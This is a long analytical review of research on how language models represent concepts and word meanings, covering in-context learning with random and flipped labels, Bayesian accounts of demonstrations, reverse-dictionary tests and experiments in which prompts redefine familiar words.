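A model with conceptual understanding connects the different ways the same thing can appear. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to various descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages, and to pictures of it. The pattern reached its highest levels only for that bridge. When the researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, so the pattern affects what the model writes. But Claude 3 Sonnet had been post-trained and had also learned from images, so the example doesn't show what pre-training on text can do by itself.

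In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) found that models' concepts of ordinary categories only partly match people's. They took 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments, in which people had rated how typical each item was of its category. People consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin is, for instance. The researchers compared these human judgments with the internal representations of more than 40 models. When they grouped the items by how close together their representations were, the groups matched the human categories fairly well, scoring about 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the one model they followed through pre-training, most of this agreement appeared early. But how close an item's representation was to that of its category had little to do with how typical people thought the item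 was, with a correlation below 0.2 for most models.

Shani and colleagues conclude that models capture the boundaries of categories but lose much of what makes them useful to people. Their finding about typicality is narrower than that. The correlations come mainly from the first step of processing, before a model has taken any context into account, and the researchers didn't ask the models which birds are typical. A model might answer that question well even if the distances between the lists of numbers it assigns to words don't reflect the answer. Word2Vec, a much older and simpler system that only assigns each word a fixed list of numbers, did better on this measure than most of the chatbot-style models, but few people would conclude that it understands birds better. The study also covered only open models, the largest with 72 billion weights.

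Beckmann and Queloz's second tier, state-of-the-world understanding, connects concepts into facts. Training fixes some of these facts. When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" make all sports more likely, while the name makes basketball more likely and other sports less likely. Other facts, such as the positions on the Othello board, change as the model reads.

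The third tier is principled understanding, in which a model finds a rule behind many separate facts. Researchers trained a very small network to add numbers on a loop of 113 numbers, as one adds hours on a clock, so that 55 + 71 gives 126 − 113 = 13. At first it memorised the sums in its training data and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the new sums right. The training procedure penalised large weights, which favoured a compact general method over stored answers.

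The network turned out to use trigonometry. It treats each number a as an angle, 2πka/113, for five different whole numbers k, and stores the cosine and sine of each angle. It combines two numbers using the standard formula cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β and its counterpart for sines. It then scores every possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is highest when c is correct. With a single k, neighbouring numbers score almost as well, but the network adds up the scores for all five, and only the correct answer scores well on every one.

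Beckmann and Queloz argue that this small network meets the main conditions philosophers set for understanding why something is so. That seems generous, because although the network no longer relies on memorised sums, it can do nothing with "13" except give it as an answer. It can't infer that thirteen lorries are more than twelve, and on Brandom's view it would hardly count as understanding the number.

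### What a single forward pass can reach

None of these examples involves written reasoning. The network that adds on a loop has one layer and answers in a single forward pass, and Othello-GPT computes the board in the same pass that produces its next move. So a single pass can reach all three tiers, at least in small networks that do only one thing. In large models, the evidence for the third tier is more mixed. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combines a rough estimate of the total, about 92, with a separate calculation of the last digit, 5. This method is more general than memorizing the sum, but less tidy than the rule children learn at school.

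A model cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass. The rules in these examples also took a great deal of training to form. Beckmann and Queloz call understanding that relies on such rules crystallised, and contrast it with fluid understanding, which means discovering a new rule while solving a problem. These examples do not show that a model can discover a new rule in a single pass.

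Large models also keep their simpler methods when they learn better ones. Beckmann and Queloz describe a "motley mix" in which memorised passages, rough shortcuts and general procedures work in parallel and together determine the output. We therefore can't tell from a correct answer which of them produced it.

In one experiment that Beckmann and Queloz describe, researchers distinguished weights that matter for many inputs from weights that matter for only a few. When they removed the second kind, the model became much worse at reciting text and at answering questions from memory, but it kept most of its ability to reason logically and to answer questions when the prompt contained the relevant information. Pre-training thus seems to supply both a store of particular facts and more general abilities for working with whatever the prompt provides, and the two are partly separable.

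## What do demonstrations in the prompt add?

Suppose a prompt gives two examples about the bridge, "A nine-tonne lorry: yes. A fifteen-tonne lorry: no", and then asks about a twelve-tonne lorry. The examples don't settle the answer, since the limit could be anywhere between nine and fifteen tonnes. But a model that has read about weight limits in pre-training can use the examples to work out what kind of question this is and what an answer should look like.

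Demonstrations sometimes change a model's answer. Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, point out that after "1 + 3 = 5" and "7 + 12 = 20", a language model continues "8 + 3 =" with 12. Ordinary arithmetic gives 11, so the extra one must come from the examples.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish two uses of demonstrations, which they call task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the demonstrations help a model identify a task it already knows, and it answers from what it learned in pre-training. In task learning, the model learns a new link between inputs and labels from the demonstrations. If demonstrations help only with recognition, a model's grasp of words comes almost entirely from pre-training, and the demonstrations just determine which part of that knowledge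 it uses.

### Random labels

Early results favoured the view that demonstrations help a model recognise a task it learned in pre-training. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six models, the largest being GPT-3 with 175 billion weights, on tasks such as judging whether a text is positive or negative. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations. In one condition, the researchers replaced every label with a random one from the same task, so a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". Demonstrations with correct labels clearly helped most models, but those with random labels helped almost as much. Scores were between 0 and 5 percentage points lower with random labels than with correct ones, averaging 2.6 points lower on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

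Other changes lowered scores more. When the researchers replaced the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source, most models lost between 3 and 16 points. With the usual way of prompting, using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points. Giving only the texts or only the labels was about as bad as giving no demonstrations. So the models were using the examples to identify the kind of text, the possible answers and the format. They had apparently learned during pre-training that a glowing review goes with "positive".

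Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, found something similar for instructions. Their models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. With a few examples to learn from, the models did as well when the instruction was an irrelevant remark about making fish stock as when it described the task. Without any examples, one model, the one with the most training on following instructions, did better when the instruction described the task.

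Min and colleagues conclude that their models didn't learn new tasks from the prompt, if learning a task means capturing which inputs go with which labels. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Averaging hides some large effects, including a loss of nearly 14 points for one model on a set of financial news. Random labels are also a weak test of learning. With two possible labels, a random one is correct half the time, so the examples contain no alternative rule for a model to learn.

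### Flipped labels

Consistently wrong labels do give a model an alternative rule to follow. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) swapped the two labels in every demonstration, so that all the positive reviews were labeled "negative" and vice versa, and scored the models' answers against the true labels. A model that ignores the examples keeps its usual score, while one that normally scores 80% and follows the examples perfectly drops to 20%.

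When the prompt contained 16 examples of each label with the labels flipped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the flipped labels. The original GPT-3 models fell only to about 50%, the level of guessing. Wei and colleagues conclude that only large models can override the usual meanings of labels. These OpenAI models differed in training as well as size, so comparing them doesn't establish this. Google's PaLM models are better evidence because they had the same training data and differed only in size. The smaller ones kept close to their usual answers, but accuracy fell as low as 31% among the larger ones.

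Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", so that a model could not rely on what the labels usually mean. This reduced accuracy much more in small models than in large ones. Versions of PaLM further trained on instructions did better with the meaningless labels than the original models, but were worse at following flipped labels. Their accuracy, scored against the correct labels, never fell below chance, as it would have if they had followed the flipped ones. The further training had apparently strengthened both the models' ability to learn new labels and their reliance on the usual meanings of familiar ones.

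Pan and colleagues separated recognition from learning on 16 datasets. They measured recognition with random labels, reasoning that a model that only recognises the task should be indifferent to which label goes with which text:

P(y | x, pairs) = P(y | x, texts, labels)

Here x is the new text and y is its label. The test of learning used numbers, letters or symbols as labels and removed all other hints about the task. The labels were reassigned for every prompt because even "0" turned out to be slightly associated with "negative".

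Recognition hardly changed with model size or the number of examples. The smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, was about 10 points better than guessing after eight randomly labelled examples. Learning improved with larger models and more examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model did about as well with arbitrary labels as with ordinary, correct ones, although the same model could not reverse "positive" and "negative" in the other study. The two studies used different tasks, but the contrast suggests that a model can learn a new label more easily than it can give up the established use of an old one.

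Pan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call learning might be an advanced form of recognition. A model could connect "0" and "1" to the concepts of a bad and a good review, which it already has, so the examples would teach it only which label goes with which concept.

### Can small models flip their labels?

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning: Why Small LLMs Cannot Flip Their Labels* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) repeated the flipped-label test on eight newer models with 1 to 12 billion weights, using up to eight demonstrations per prompt. The "semantic override rate" was exactly zero for every model on every task. Krishna Kumar concludes that demonstrations adjust what a model already does but cannot change what a label means to it.

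The measure cannot support this conclusion. An answer counts as an override only if it matches both the true label and the flipped one. These are always different, so the rate would be zero whatever the models did. The accuracy scores are more informative. These are the percentages of true labels on a set of film reviews, by number of flipped examples:

| Model | None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
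| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 90.5 | 78.5 | 83.4 | 66.4 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 90.4 | 86.6 | 76.4 | 68.6 | 47.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 89.6 | 90.1 | 85.0 | 73.0 | 63.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 94.1 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 84.8 | 81.6 |

After eight flipped examples, the base Llama model gave the flipped label 62.6% of the time, not counting answers that were neither positive nor negative, which Krishna Kumar left out. A small model can evidently flip its labels much of the time. The base model also did so more often than its instruction-tuned version, as Wei and colleagues would have predicted. The result probably understates the effect of the examples, because every prompt began by asking the model to classify the review as positive or negative, and a model that gave the true label may have been following that instruction.

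The conclusion seems better supported for tasks with more than two labels. When the examples shifted the labels for four news topics round by one, so that sports stories were labelled "business" and so on, the instruction-tuned Llama model gave the true topic 43.9% of the time and the shifted one only 20.8%, so the examples confused the model more than they taught it the shifted labels.

Krishna Kumar also argues that correct demonstrations merely refine what a model would have said anyway. This is consistent with the film review results, where the same model gave the same answer with and without examples about 90% of the time. But when the task was to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, eight correct examples raised accuracy from 40.6% to 78.4%, and the model kept its original answer in only about a third of cases.

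### Updating the odds between tasks

In 2021, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed that in-context learning is a form of Bayesian inference, which means revising the probabilities of several hypotheses as evidence comes in. The hypotheses here are tasks that the model knows from pre-training. The prompt changes how probable each task is, and the model's answer averages over them:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

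Suppose there are just two tasks, labelling reviews in the usual way and labelling them in reverse. Reversed labels are rare in ordinary text, so let the odds in favour of the reversed task start at 1 to 99. Suppose also that each flipped example is nine times likelier under the reversed task than under the usual one. After n flipped examples, the odds are

(1/99) × 9ⁿ

This gives odds of about 0.09 after one example, 0.8 after two and 7.4 after three, so the probability of the reversed task rises from 1% to 8%, 45% and then 88%. A model that worked like this would produce both of the classic results. It would keep to the usual labels at first and then switch quite suddenly. It would also ignore random labels, because each correctly labelled example divides the odds by nine and each wrongly labelled one multiplies them by nine. After eight of each, the odds are back at 1 to 99.

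Chiang and Yogatama (2026), in *Pelican Soup Framework*, derive a more general result for an idealised model that never contradicts itself. Over T examples, its average log probability for the correct label satisfies

average log P(correct label) ≥ (1/T) × log P(task)

where P(task) is how probable the model considers this use of the labels before it has seen any examples. If that is 1%, the right-hand side is −4.6/T. Over ten examples, the model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct label is then at least 63%, and over fifty it is at least 91%. The rarer a label's meaning was in the training text, the more examples the model may need.

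A related experiment used pronouns, which stand for different people in different texts. Its prompts gave GPT-2 Large, which has only 774 million weights, reviews followed by "he thought" or "she thought", with one pronoun for each kind of review. With pronouns, the model labelled 65.3% of one set of film reviews correctly, compared with 63.0% with ordinary labels and 51.7% with "foo" and "bar". The scores are low, and on some datasets pronouns did no better than ordinary labels, but the results suggest that small models fail with "foo" and "bar" partly because they have had little training on such words.

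One weakness of the Bayesian account is that it can easily fit any result. With the numbers above, eight flipped examples would make the odds more than 400,000 to 1 in favour of the reversed task, yet the smaller Gemma model in the table still gave the true label four times out of five. The account can explain this if each example is only 1.5 times likelier under the reversed task, since the odds then reach only 0.26 to 1. But unless somebody measures these numbers independently, the account describes the results without predicting them.

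It also depends on which tasks we assume the model considers. Suppose we include the possibility that the labels are random, and that each task gives its own labels 90% of the time. After eight correct and eight wrong examples, the labels are about 3,500 times more likely under chance than under the usual task. An ideal reasoner might well start guessing at that point, but the models in the random-label experiment did not.

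Chiang and Yogatama criticise Xie and colleagues for assuming that a hidden Markov model generates the training text. In such a process, each word depends only on a current hidden state, and each hidden state only on the one before, which is a crude picture of how people write. Chiang and Yogatama's own framework avoids this assumption but assumes that the training text has no contradictions and that the model has learned it perfectly. Krishna Kumar cites two studies that count against the Bayesian account. One found that models' predictions violate a consistency condition that Bayesian inference has to meet. According to the other, examples in the prompt cannot overcome the effect of the associations a label has from pre-training. In the two-task calculation, by contrast, enough examples overcome any prior above zero.

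Even if the account is right, using demonstrations can involve reasoning as well as memory. Working out from a few examples which task someone has in mind is an inference, because the examples support some conclusions better than others. A model that did this in its forward pass would be reasoning about the prompt, using what it learned in pre-training.

### Naming what a description describes

Most of these experiments are about labels, which are a small part of language. In *Human-like conceptual representations emerge from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a reverse dictionary task, which is closer to understanding words. The model had to supply the word that matched a description. Each prompt listed descriptions of everyday objects, each followed by an arrow and the object's name, and ended with a new description and an arrow.

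The study used 1,854 objects from a public database, drawing the demonstrations from a fifth of them and testing the models on the rest. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected name or a listed synonym. LLaMA3-70B, a base model, was right 79.5% of the time with one demonstration and 89.5% with 24. Further demonstrations added very little.

The demonstrations can't have taught the model the words it was tested on, because they were about other things. The pair "a small very thin pancake ⇒ crepe" shows that the answer should be a short name and not, say, a comment on the description, but it contains no information about the moon. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of 15 models by the same group, also tested models without demonstrations, simply asking what the description "can be called as". Scores were on average 25.2% lower than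 with 24 demonstrations. The phrase is odd English, so better wording might have narrowed the gap.

Xu and colleagues then tested whether the model was only copying patterns from the prompt. They gave LLaMA3-70B a prompt that described Earth's natural satellite, gave its name as "K", then repeated the description and asked for the name. With only this example, the model answered "K". As the researchers added more correct examples about other objects, the model shifted from "K" to "moon". The same happened when the wrong name was a string of random letters or the word for another object.

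None of the added examples mentioned the moon, so the model must have learned the link between the description and the word in pre-training, and it already had that link when it answered "K". The added examples led the model to use it and find the right name instead of repeating one. The Bayesian account describes this well, because each correct example is more likely if the task is to name things, and a single wrong name then looks like a mistake.

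Another condition makes it even less likely that the model was just copying. The prompt included the correct name for the description being tested, so copying would have been enough. Yet the model did slightly worse as the researchers added examples about other objects, and eventually fell below its average for descriptions it hadn't seen. It seems to have worked out the name again instead of copying it from the prompt.

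The smaller LLaMA3-8B also recovered some accuracy but never returned to its normal level, and it did especially badly when the wrong name was a meaningless letter or string. As with flipped labels, a larger model made better use of the examples. But flipped labels all conflict with pre-training, whereas here only one example does and the correct ones agree with it. The result shows that a model can set aside a misleading example, but it doesn't show that examples could give a familiar word a new meaning. The experiments on redefined words address that question.

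LLaMA3-70B wrote no reasoning in any of these tests. It had no post-training, the demonstrations contained no intermediate steps, and it gave the name straight after the arrow. Whether it reasoned internally is less clear. It still scored 83.0% on new descriptions written by GPT-3.5, so it wasn't just recalling memorised definitions. But shuffling all the words in the original descriptions only lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 77.5%. Words such as "thin" and "pancake" are often enough to suggest "crepe", so most of the score could come from a fairly rich kind of association.

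Xu and colleagues also measured how similar the model's activations at the arrow were for every pair of objects, and compared the resulting pattern with the one produced by 120 demonstrations. The correlation was already 0.80 after a single demonstration, and 0.97 after 24. Most of the structure was therefore in place after one demonstration, and further demonstrations refined it.

This structure was also closer to human categories than the results of Shani and colleagues, who mostly examined the first step of processing, might suggest. When Xu and colleagues assigned each object to the category whose average it most resembled, they got 90.6% right, compared with 77.9% for an older system that stores one fixed list of numbers per word. The model's similarities differed most from people's judgments when those judgments depended on colour, as Chalmers's discussion of thinkers without senses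 would suggest.

### Is it all extrapolation from training data?

Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues propose a general theory that would cover all of these results. They argue that models work by "context-directed extrapolation", meaning that a model extends patterns from its training data to a new case, and the prompt determines which patterns it extends. Demonstrations in the prompt play this role in a base model, and after instruction tuning a plain request can too. They present this as a middle position between the view that models only string together likely words, which the sum with the extra one already refutes, and the view that models have advanced, human-like reasoning.

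How much reasoning the theory denies to models depends on what "reasoning" means. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues use a scale of thinking skills from educational research. They accept that models reach the level called "understand", which includes classifying, comparing and inferring, but not the next level, "apply". A student who has learned what a verb is and can pick out familiar verbs is at the "understand" level. A linguist who works out the word classes of an unfamiliar language is at the "apply" level, because nobody has told her which generalisation to make. So if reasoning just means inferring one claim from others that support it, the theory allows that models do some reasoning.

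One of their arguments is that whoever writes the demonstrations has already found the pattern, and the model only has to continue it. This is fair for the labelling experiments, in which the researchers chose the rule and illustrated it up to 32 times. It is less convincing for the sums, because nobody told the model to add one. The model had to find a rule that fit two examples, which is a small part of the work that the argument assigns to the user.

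They also point out that in-context learning depends on training data. For example, models can continue a repeated sequence of random tokens, but they do it less well when the tokens were rare in pre-training. They add that every explanation of in-context learning, including the Bayesian one, relies on what the model learned before. This is probably true, but it concerns how models acquired the ability. A method can come from past learning and still be a way of reasoning, as long division is. To show that models don't reason, one would have to show that the process itself falls short of reasoning, and "extrapolation" is too vague a description to do that.

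Most of their evidence comes from GPT-4 and earlier models, although they argue that reasoning models are not fundamentally different. Current models prove new theorems, and it is hard to see how classifying and comparing could be enough for that. A defender might reply that models extrapolate from the enormous amount of mathematics in their training data, but no result could count against the theory if any success can be explained as extrapolation and any failure as a sign of missing data.

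Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues consider a test fair only if both memory and context-directed extrapolation are unlikely explanations of the model's success. The condition on extrapolation is useful only if researchers specify in advance what extrapolation can't do. For example, they could take a model whose entire training text they can search, and invent a language whose word classes resemble none described in that text. They would prompt the model with sentences in this language, without worked examples of the analysis, and ask it to judge new sentences for which the word classes of familiar languages lead to the wrong answer.

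If the model judged those sentences about as reliably as sentences in a language it knew well, it would have done what the linguist does, and the theory would be false. If it kept treating the new words as ordinary nouns and verbs, the theory would gain some support. A moderate drop in accuracy would be harder to interpret, because linguists make more mistakes with unfamiliar languages too.

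## Which meaning does a model use when the prompt redefines a word?

A redefinition states a word's new meaning, for example that "plum" means bridge, whereas a model has to infer from demonstrations what a label or name stands for. When a prompt redefines a word, researchers can count how often the model uses the stated meaning and how often it uses the one it learned in pre-training.

### From π to invented verbs

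*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test of this kind, a set of 1,244 questions called Redefine. It was one of the winners of a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. A typical prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for the first digit of π, with 4 and 3 as the options. People who checked a sample agreed with the intended answer every time. In every series of models, the largest did worse than the smallest, and in more than half, the largest did no better than chance.

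McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in pre-training. But the smallest models may have scored better without understanding the redefinitions. A model that tends to repeat what it has just read would also choose 4, because the prompt contains "462" and no 3.

The trend also depended on the prompt. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), a single demonstration flattened the decline, or reversed it at the largest sizes, on every contest task tested. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, gave the Redefine questions to three current models. GPT-6 Astra followed the stated meaning 99.8% of the time, GPT-5.6 Terra 95.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 63.0%. Without the redefinition, the two GPT models gave the usual meaning about 98% of the time, so the redefinition changed their answers.

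Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues (2022), in *WinoDict*, avoided the conflict with stored meanings by inventing words. Their prompts defined the verb "to plest", for example, as to be scared of something or want to avoid it. The model had to decide who "they" were in "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they plested violence." Given five demonstrations, Google's 540-billion-weight PaLM was right 78.6% of the time on one set of such sentences. This compares with 95.6% when the sentences contained the original English words and 52.0% when the prompt didn't define the invented words.

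When familiar words replaced the invented ones but the definitions stayed the same, PaLM's score fell to 75.6%, and on a second set it fell from 68.5% to 60.4%, evidently because the words' existing meanings interfered. With invented words, a one-word synonym helped more than a dictionary definition, raising the score on the first set to 88.4%. So PaLM was better at swapping one word for another than at working out a meaning from a description, and a test that redefines "plum" as "bridge" requires only the swap.

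### Ripe programmers

The translation study by Wu and colleagues, in which the Mandarin word for "programmer" came to mean "apple", covered 150 nouns for animals, fruits, vehicles, occupations and musical instruments. In the main experiment, each noun took a new meaning from a category other than its own and appeared in two sentences, one suited to its familiar meaning and one to the new meaning. Nine models produced 54,000 translations, of which 75% contained only the new meaning, 19% contained only the familiar meaning, and the rest contained both or neither.

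A second experiment gave words new meanings from the same category, such as one fruit for another, so that both the old and new meanings suited the sentence. The models used the new meaning in 80% of translations, slightly more often than in the first experiment, so they were not adopting it just to make sense of an odd sentence.

The researchers introduced the definitions in five ways. These are the percentages of translations that used the new meaning:

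| How the prompt introduced the definition | Different category | Same category |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on your knowledge of Mandarin and ignore new rules | 59.7 | 63.4 |
| A rule in a language game | 71.7 | 77.3 |
| A rule of a newly documented variety of Mandarin | 77.5 | 82.0 |
| A bare lexicon entry | 82.0 | 87.4 |
| Use the lexicon even where it conflicts with standard Mandarin | 84.5 | 87.9 |

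Opposite instructions thus made a difference of only about 25 percentage points. The instruction to ignore new rules is odd, because the prompt then states one. A model might also take "X means Y" as a fact about Mandarin instead of a new rule. Still, seven of the nine models used the new meaning more than half the time when told to ignore new rules.

Other results suggest that the stored meaning competes with the stated one. Models used the new meaning in 71% of cases for the most common nouns and 79% for the rarest, as expected if they form stronger associations with words that appear more often in their training data. The word frequencies come from a Mandarin corpus, which is only a rough guide to each model's training data. Whether the sentence suited the new meaning had a larger effect. Models used the new meaning 86% of the time when it did, and 64% when the sentence suited the familiar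 meaning.

In all four families with a smaller and a larger model, the larger one used the new meaning more often. The rates ranged from 25% for DeepSeek-LLM-7B to 98% for Gemma-3-27B. Larger models also followed flipped labels more readily, but the effect of size was the opposite in the Redefine contest. A higher rate isn't always better, because a model makes a mistake if it uses the new meaning when told to ignore it.

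Replacing "means" with "may mean" in the definition reduced use of the new meaning from 75% to 57%. The drop was 25 points in sentences that suited the familiar meaning, but only 11 points in those that suited the new one. A careful translator would do roughly the same, because an uncertain definition is a reason to give the sentence more weight. Stating the definition five times in a row lowered the rate slightly, from 75% to 72%, whereas placing one copy before the task and another after the sentence raised it to 87%.

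### What reasoning changed

Wu and colleagues then repeated the main experiment with reasoning switched on in three models. GPT-5.5 followed the instructions almost perfectly. When told to ignore new rules, its use of the new meaning fell from 29% to zero, and it gave the familiar translation 97% of the time. With the other four introductions, it used the new meaning more than 99% of the time.

The two Qwen models changed in the other direction. Across all five introductions, Qwen3-8B's use of the new meaning rose from 57% to 98.6%, and Qwen3-32B's rose from 88% to 99.6%. One introduction, used in a fifth of the prompts, told the models to ignore new rules. Even if every exception occurred in those prompts, Qwen3-8B used the new meaning despite that instruction at least 93% of the time, and Qwen3-32B at least 97%.

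Reasoning therefore made each model's choice of meaning more uniform, but whether the model favoured the prompt or pre-training, and whether that choice was right, depended on the model. The three models reason in different ways and had different limits on how much they could write, so we can't tell from this study why GPT-5.5 took the instruction into account and the Qwen models didn't.

### How a later sentence can undo a definition

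Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, tested whether a model revises its interpretation of an instruction based on what comes next, much as people often do. For each of the 870 ordered pairs of 30 common English words, they told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as the other.

For example, the model has to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray", either with no instruction or after being told to interpret "letter" as "mouse". Averaged over all the word pairs, the natural word (here "mouse") had a probability of 18% without the instruction, and the substitute (here "letter") had almost none. With the instruction, the substitute rose to 59% and the natural word fell to 2%.

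The researchers then inserted one more sentence between the instruction and the sentence to be completed, without saying why it was there:

| Instruction | Inserted sentence | Effect on the model's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret "letter" as "mouse" | "The letter eats crumbs" | Hardly any: it still prefers "letter" |
| Interpret "mouse" as "letter" | "The letter eats crumbs" | Switches from "mouse" to "letter" |
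| Interpret "letter" as "mouse" | "The mouse eats crumbs" | Switches from "letter" to "mouse" |
| Interpret "mouse" as "letter" | "The mouse eats crumbs" | "Mouse" becomes less likely, but "letter" gains little |

Goworek and Dubossarsky suggest that the model treats the definition as evidence about the word's meaning and weighs it against how the next sentence uses the word. The sentence "The letter eats crumbs" agrees with the first instruction and contradicts the second.

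A simpler explanation for much of the table is that the model may only be repeating the word it has just read in the inserted sentence, since it switches to that word in both reversals. But repetition can't explain all the results, because the repeated word becomes less likely in the last row. The inserted sentences also had almost no effect when no instruction came before them. The researchers acknowledge that their experiment can't separate a change of interpretation from effects such as repetition.

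The test's instruction is also ambiguous. Someone told to interpret "letter" as "mouse" has learned how to read "letter", but may reasonably go on writing "mouse" for the animal. The researchers tried one wording that told the model to change only how it read the words, not how it used them, and report the same overall pattern on a subset of 56 pairs, so the model apparently didn't keep reading and writing separate. They tested only one model, and it wrote no reasoning before it answered.

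### When the definition is missing

Contracts and manuals often define a familiar word once and then use it for many pages. A system that retrieves only some of those pages may never give the model the definition. In one contract that Wu and Xiao discuss, "Trademarks" covers only the names on an attached list, and a later clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Without the definition, GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly answered that the clause covered a similar name that was not on the list. It corrected its answer when given the definition.

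A controlled experiment measured the problem using invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a group of restaurants, with multiple-choice questions that didn't include the definitions. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 44% of the questions about redefined common words wrong, compared with 25% for invented words and 15% for words in their usual sense. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 37%, 13% and 4%. Rarity can't explain this order, since the invented words were the rarest. Redefined words were probably hardest because a familiar word already has a plausible meaning, and the model has no sign that this meaning is wrong.

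The errors were also hard to detect. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 229 of 761 questions wrongly. When asked each of those 229 questions ten more times, it repeated the same wrong answer every time for 93 of them. On redefined common words, its stated confidence distinguished wrong answers from right ones no better than chance.

Supplying the definition from the source raised the model's accuracy from 70% to 97%. When the model wrote its own explanation of the term, accuracy reached only 71%, because the explanation corrected 86 wrong answers but made 79 right ones wrong. Pre-training can't supply a meaning that somebody has just made up, however much the model writes about it. On questions about real contracts, the source definition corrected only about half of the errors, but that figure is less reliable because a model wrote the answer key. When two other models checked 20 of the contract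 questions, both agreed with the key on only 13.

The errors show that a model can follow almost every definition it receives and still default to the stored meaning whenever the definition is absent. They don't show a poor grasp of language, because a person who hadn't seen the definition might make the same mistakes, and the study has no human comparison.

### What happens to the old meaning inside the model?

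A model that gives the new meaning hasn't necessarily stopped using the old one. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, looked for traces of it in 11 models. One prompt defined "doctor" as "forest" and asked for a word related to "doctor". The measure was how much more probable the model found "forest" than "hospital":

S = log P(forest) − log P(hospital)

A control prompt gave the same new meaning to a vaguer word, such as "class", which has no particular connection with hospitals. For one small Gemma model, S was 8.0 with "doctor", or odds of about 3,000 to 1 in favor of "forest", and averaged 16.6 with the vaguer words, or about 17 million to 1. The model would have answered "forest" either way, so counting answers would not have shown the influence of the old meaning.

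All 11 models showed this influence on average, although it was usually smaller than in the example. It reduced the odds in favour of the new meaning by a factor of roughly 4 to 15. For most types of redefinition, the effect was larger when the model already had a stronger association between the familiar words, but not when the new meaning was the opposite of the old, as in "small means big".

Wang then tried to undo the effect in five small models, using these opposites, by copying internal activity from the control prompt into the prompt with the familiar word. Copying it at three places (the word being defined, its new meaning, and the later use of the word) restored 92% to 106% of the lost preference. When the activity at the new meaning came from a different definition, the recovery was smaller in all 142 cases. So the model needed the right information about the new meaning, and suppressing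 the old one was not enough. But the other definition usually contained a different word, so this information may be little more than which word the prompt gave.

### Rearranging familiar words

Context can also change how a model represents a word even when the prompt doesn't define the word. In *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed common words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a grid. They then gave Llama 3.1 8B a long list of words produced by stepping from one neighbour to the next. The prompt didn't include the grid itself, but after enough steps the model's internal representations of the words formed roughly the same shape.

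They measured this with a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average internal activity for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. The sum falls as the activity for neighbouring words becomes more alike. It reached its lowest point shortly before the model became good at choosing a valid next word.

A model could also choose valid words by simple copying, such as finding an earlier "apple" and repeating what came after it. If each of n words is equally likely at every step, the chance that a given word has appeared within l steps is 1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ, or 87% for 25 words and 50 steps. The model's accuracy rose slowly at first and then quickly. This doesn't match the curve given by the formula, which is evidence against the simplest kinds of copying.

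Strong existing associations were harder to displace. When the researchers put the days of the week in a new circular order, the usual order still dominated the model's representations, and the new one appeared in less prominent dimensions. But the model learned to follow the new order, so it seems to have kept both, and its answers didn't simply depend on which was more prominent.

Park and colleagues connect their results to the theory that a word's meaning is its role among other words. The connection is loose, because no one can infer anything about apples from the fact that "apple" comes next to "sand" in a list. A better test is whether the model can use the new arrangement for something else.

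Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, found that models often can't use the meanings they learn from a prompt. They call a representation "deployable" if it affects how the model responds to a given prompt and "inert" if it is present but has no effect. They gave four open models a walk through a grid of words, followed by examples of a simple rule, such as "go from each word to the one two places below it", and asked them to apply the rule to a new word. The models were right about 40% of the time on the smallest grid and generally less often on larger ones. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some exceeded 75%, so difficulty with the rule can't explain most of the failures.

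Reasoning models did better when the words lay along a line. But even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest models tested, did very badly on grids. Both Gemini models were almost perfect once the prompt described the grid. Newer models may do better, but the comparison suggests that a model can use a meaning more flexibly when the prompt states it than when the model has to infer it from how a word is used.

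### Understanding, obedience or copying?

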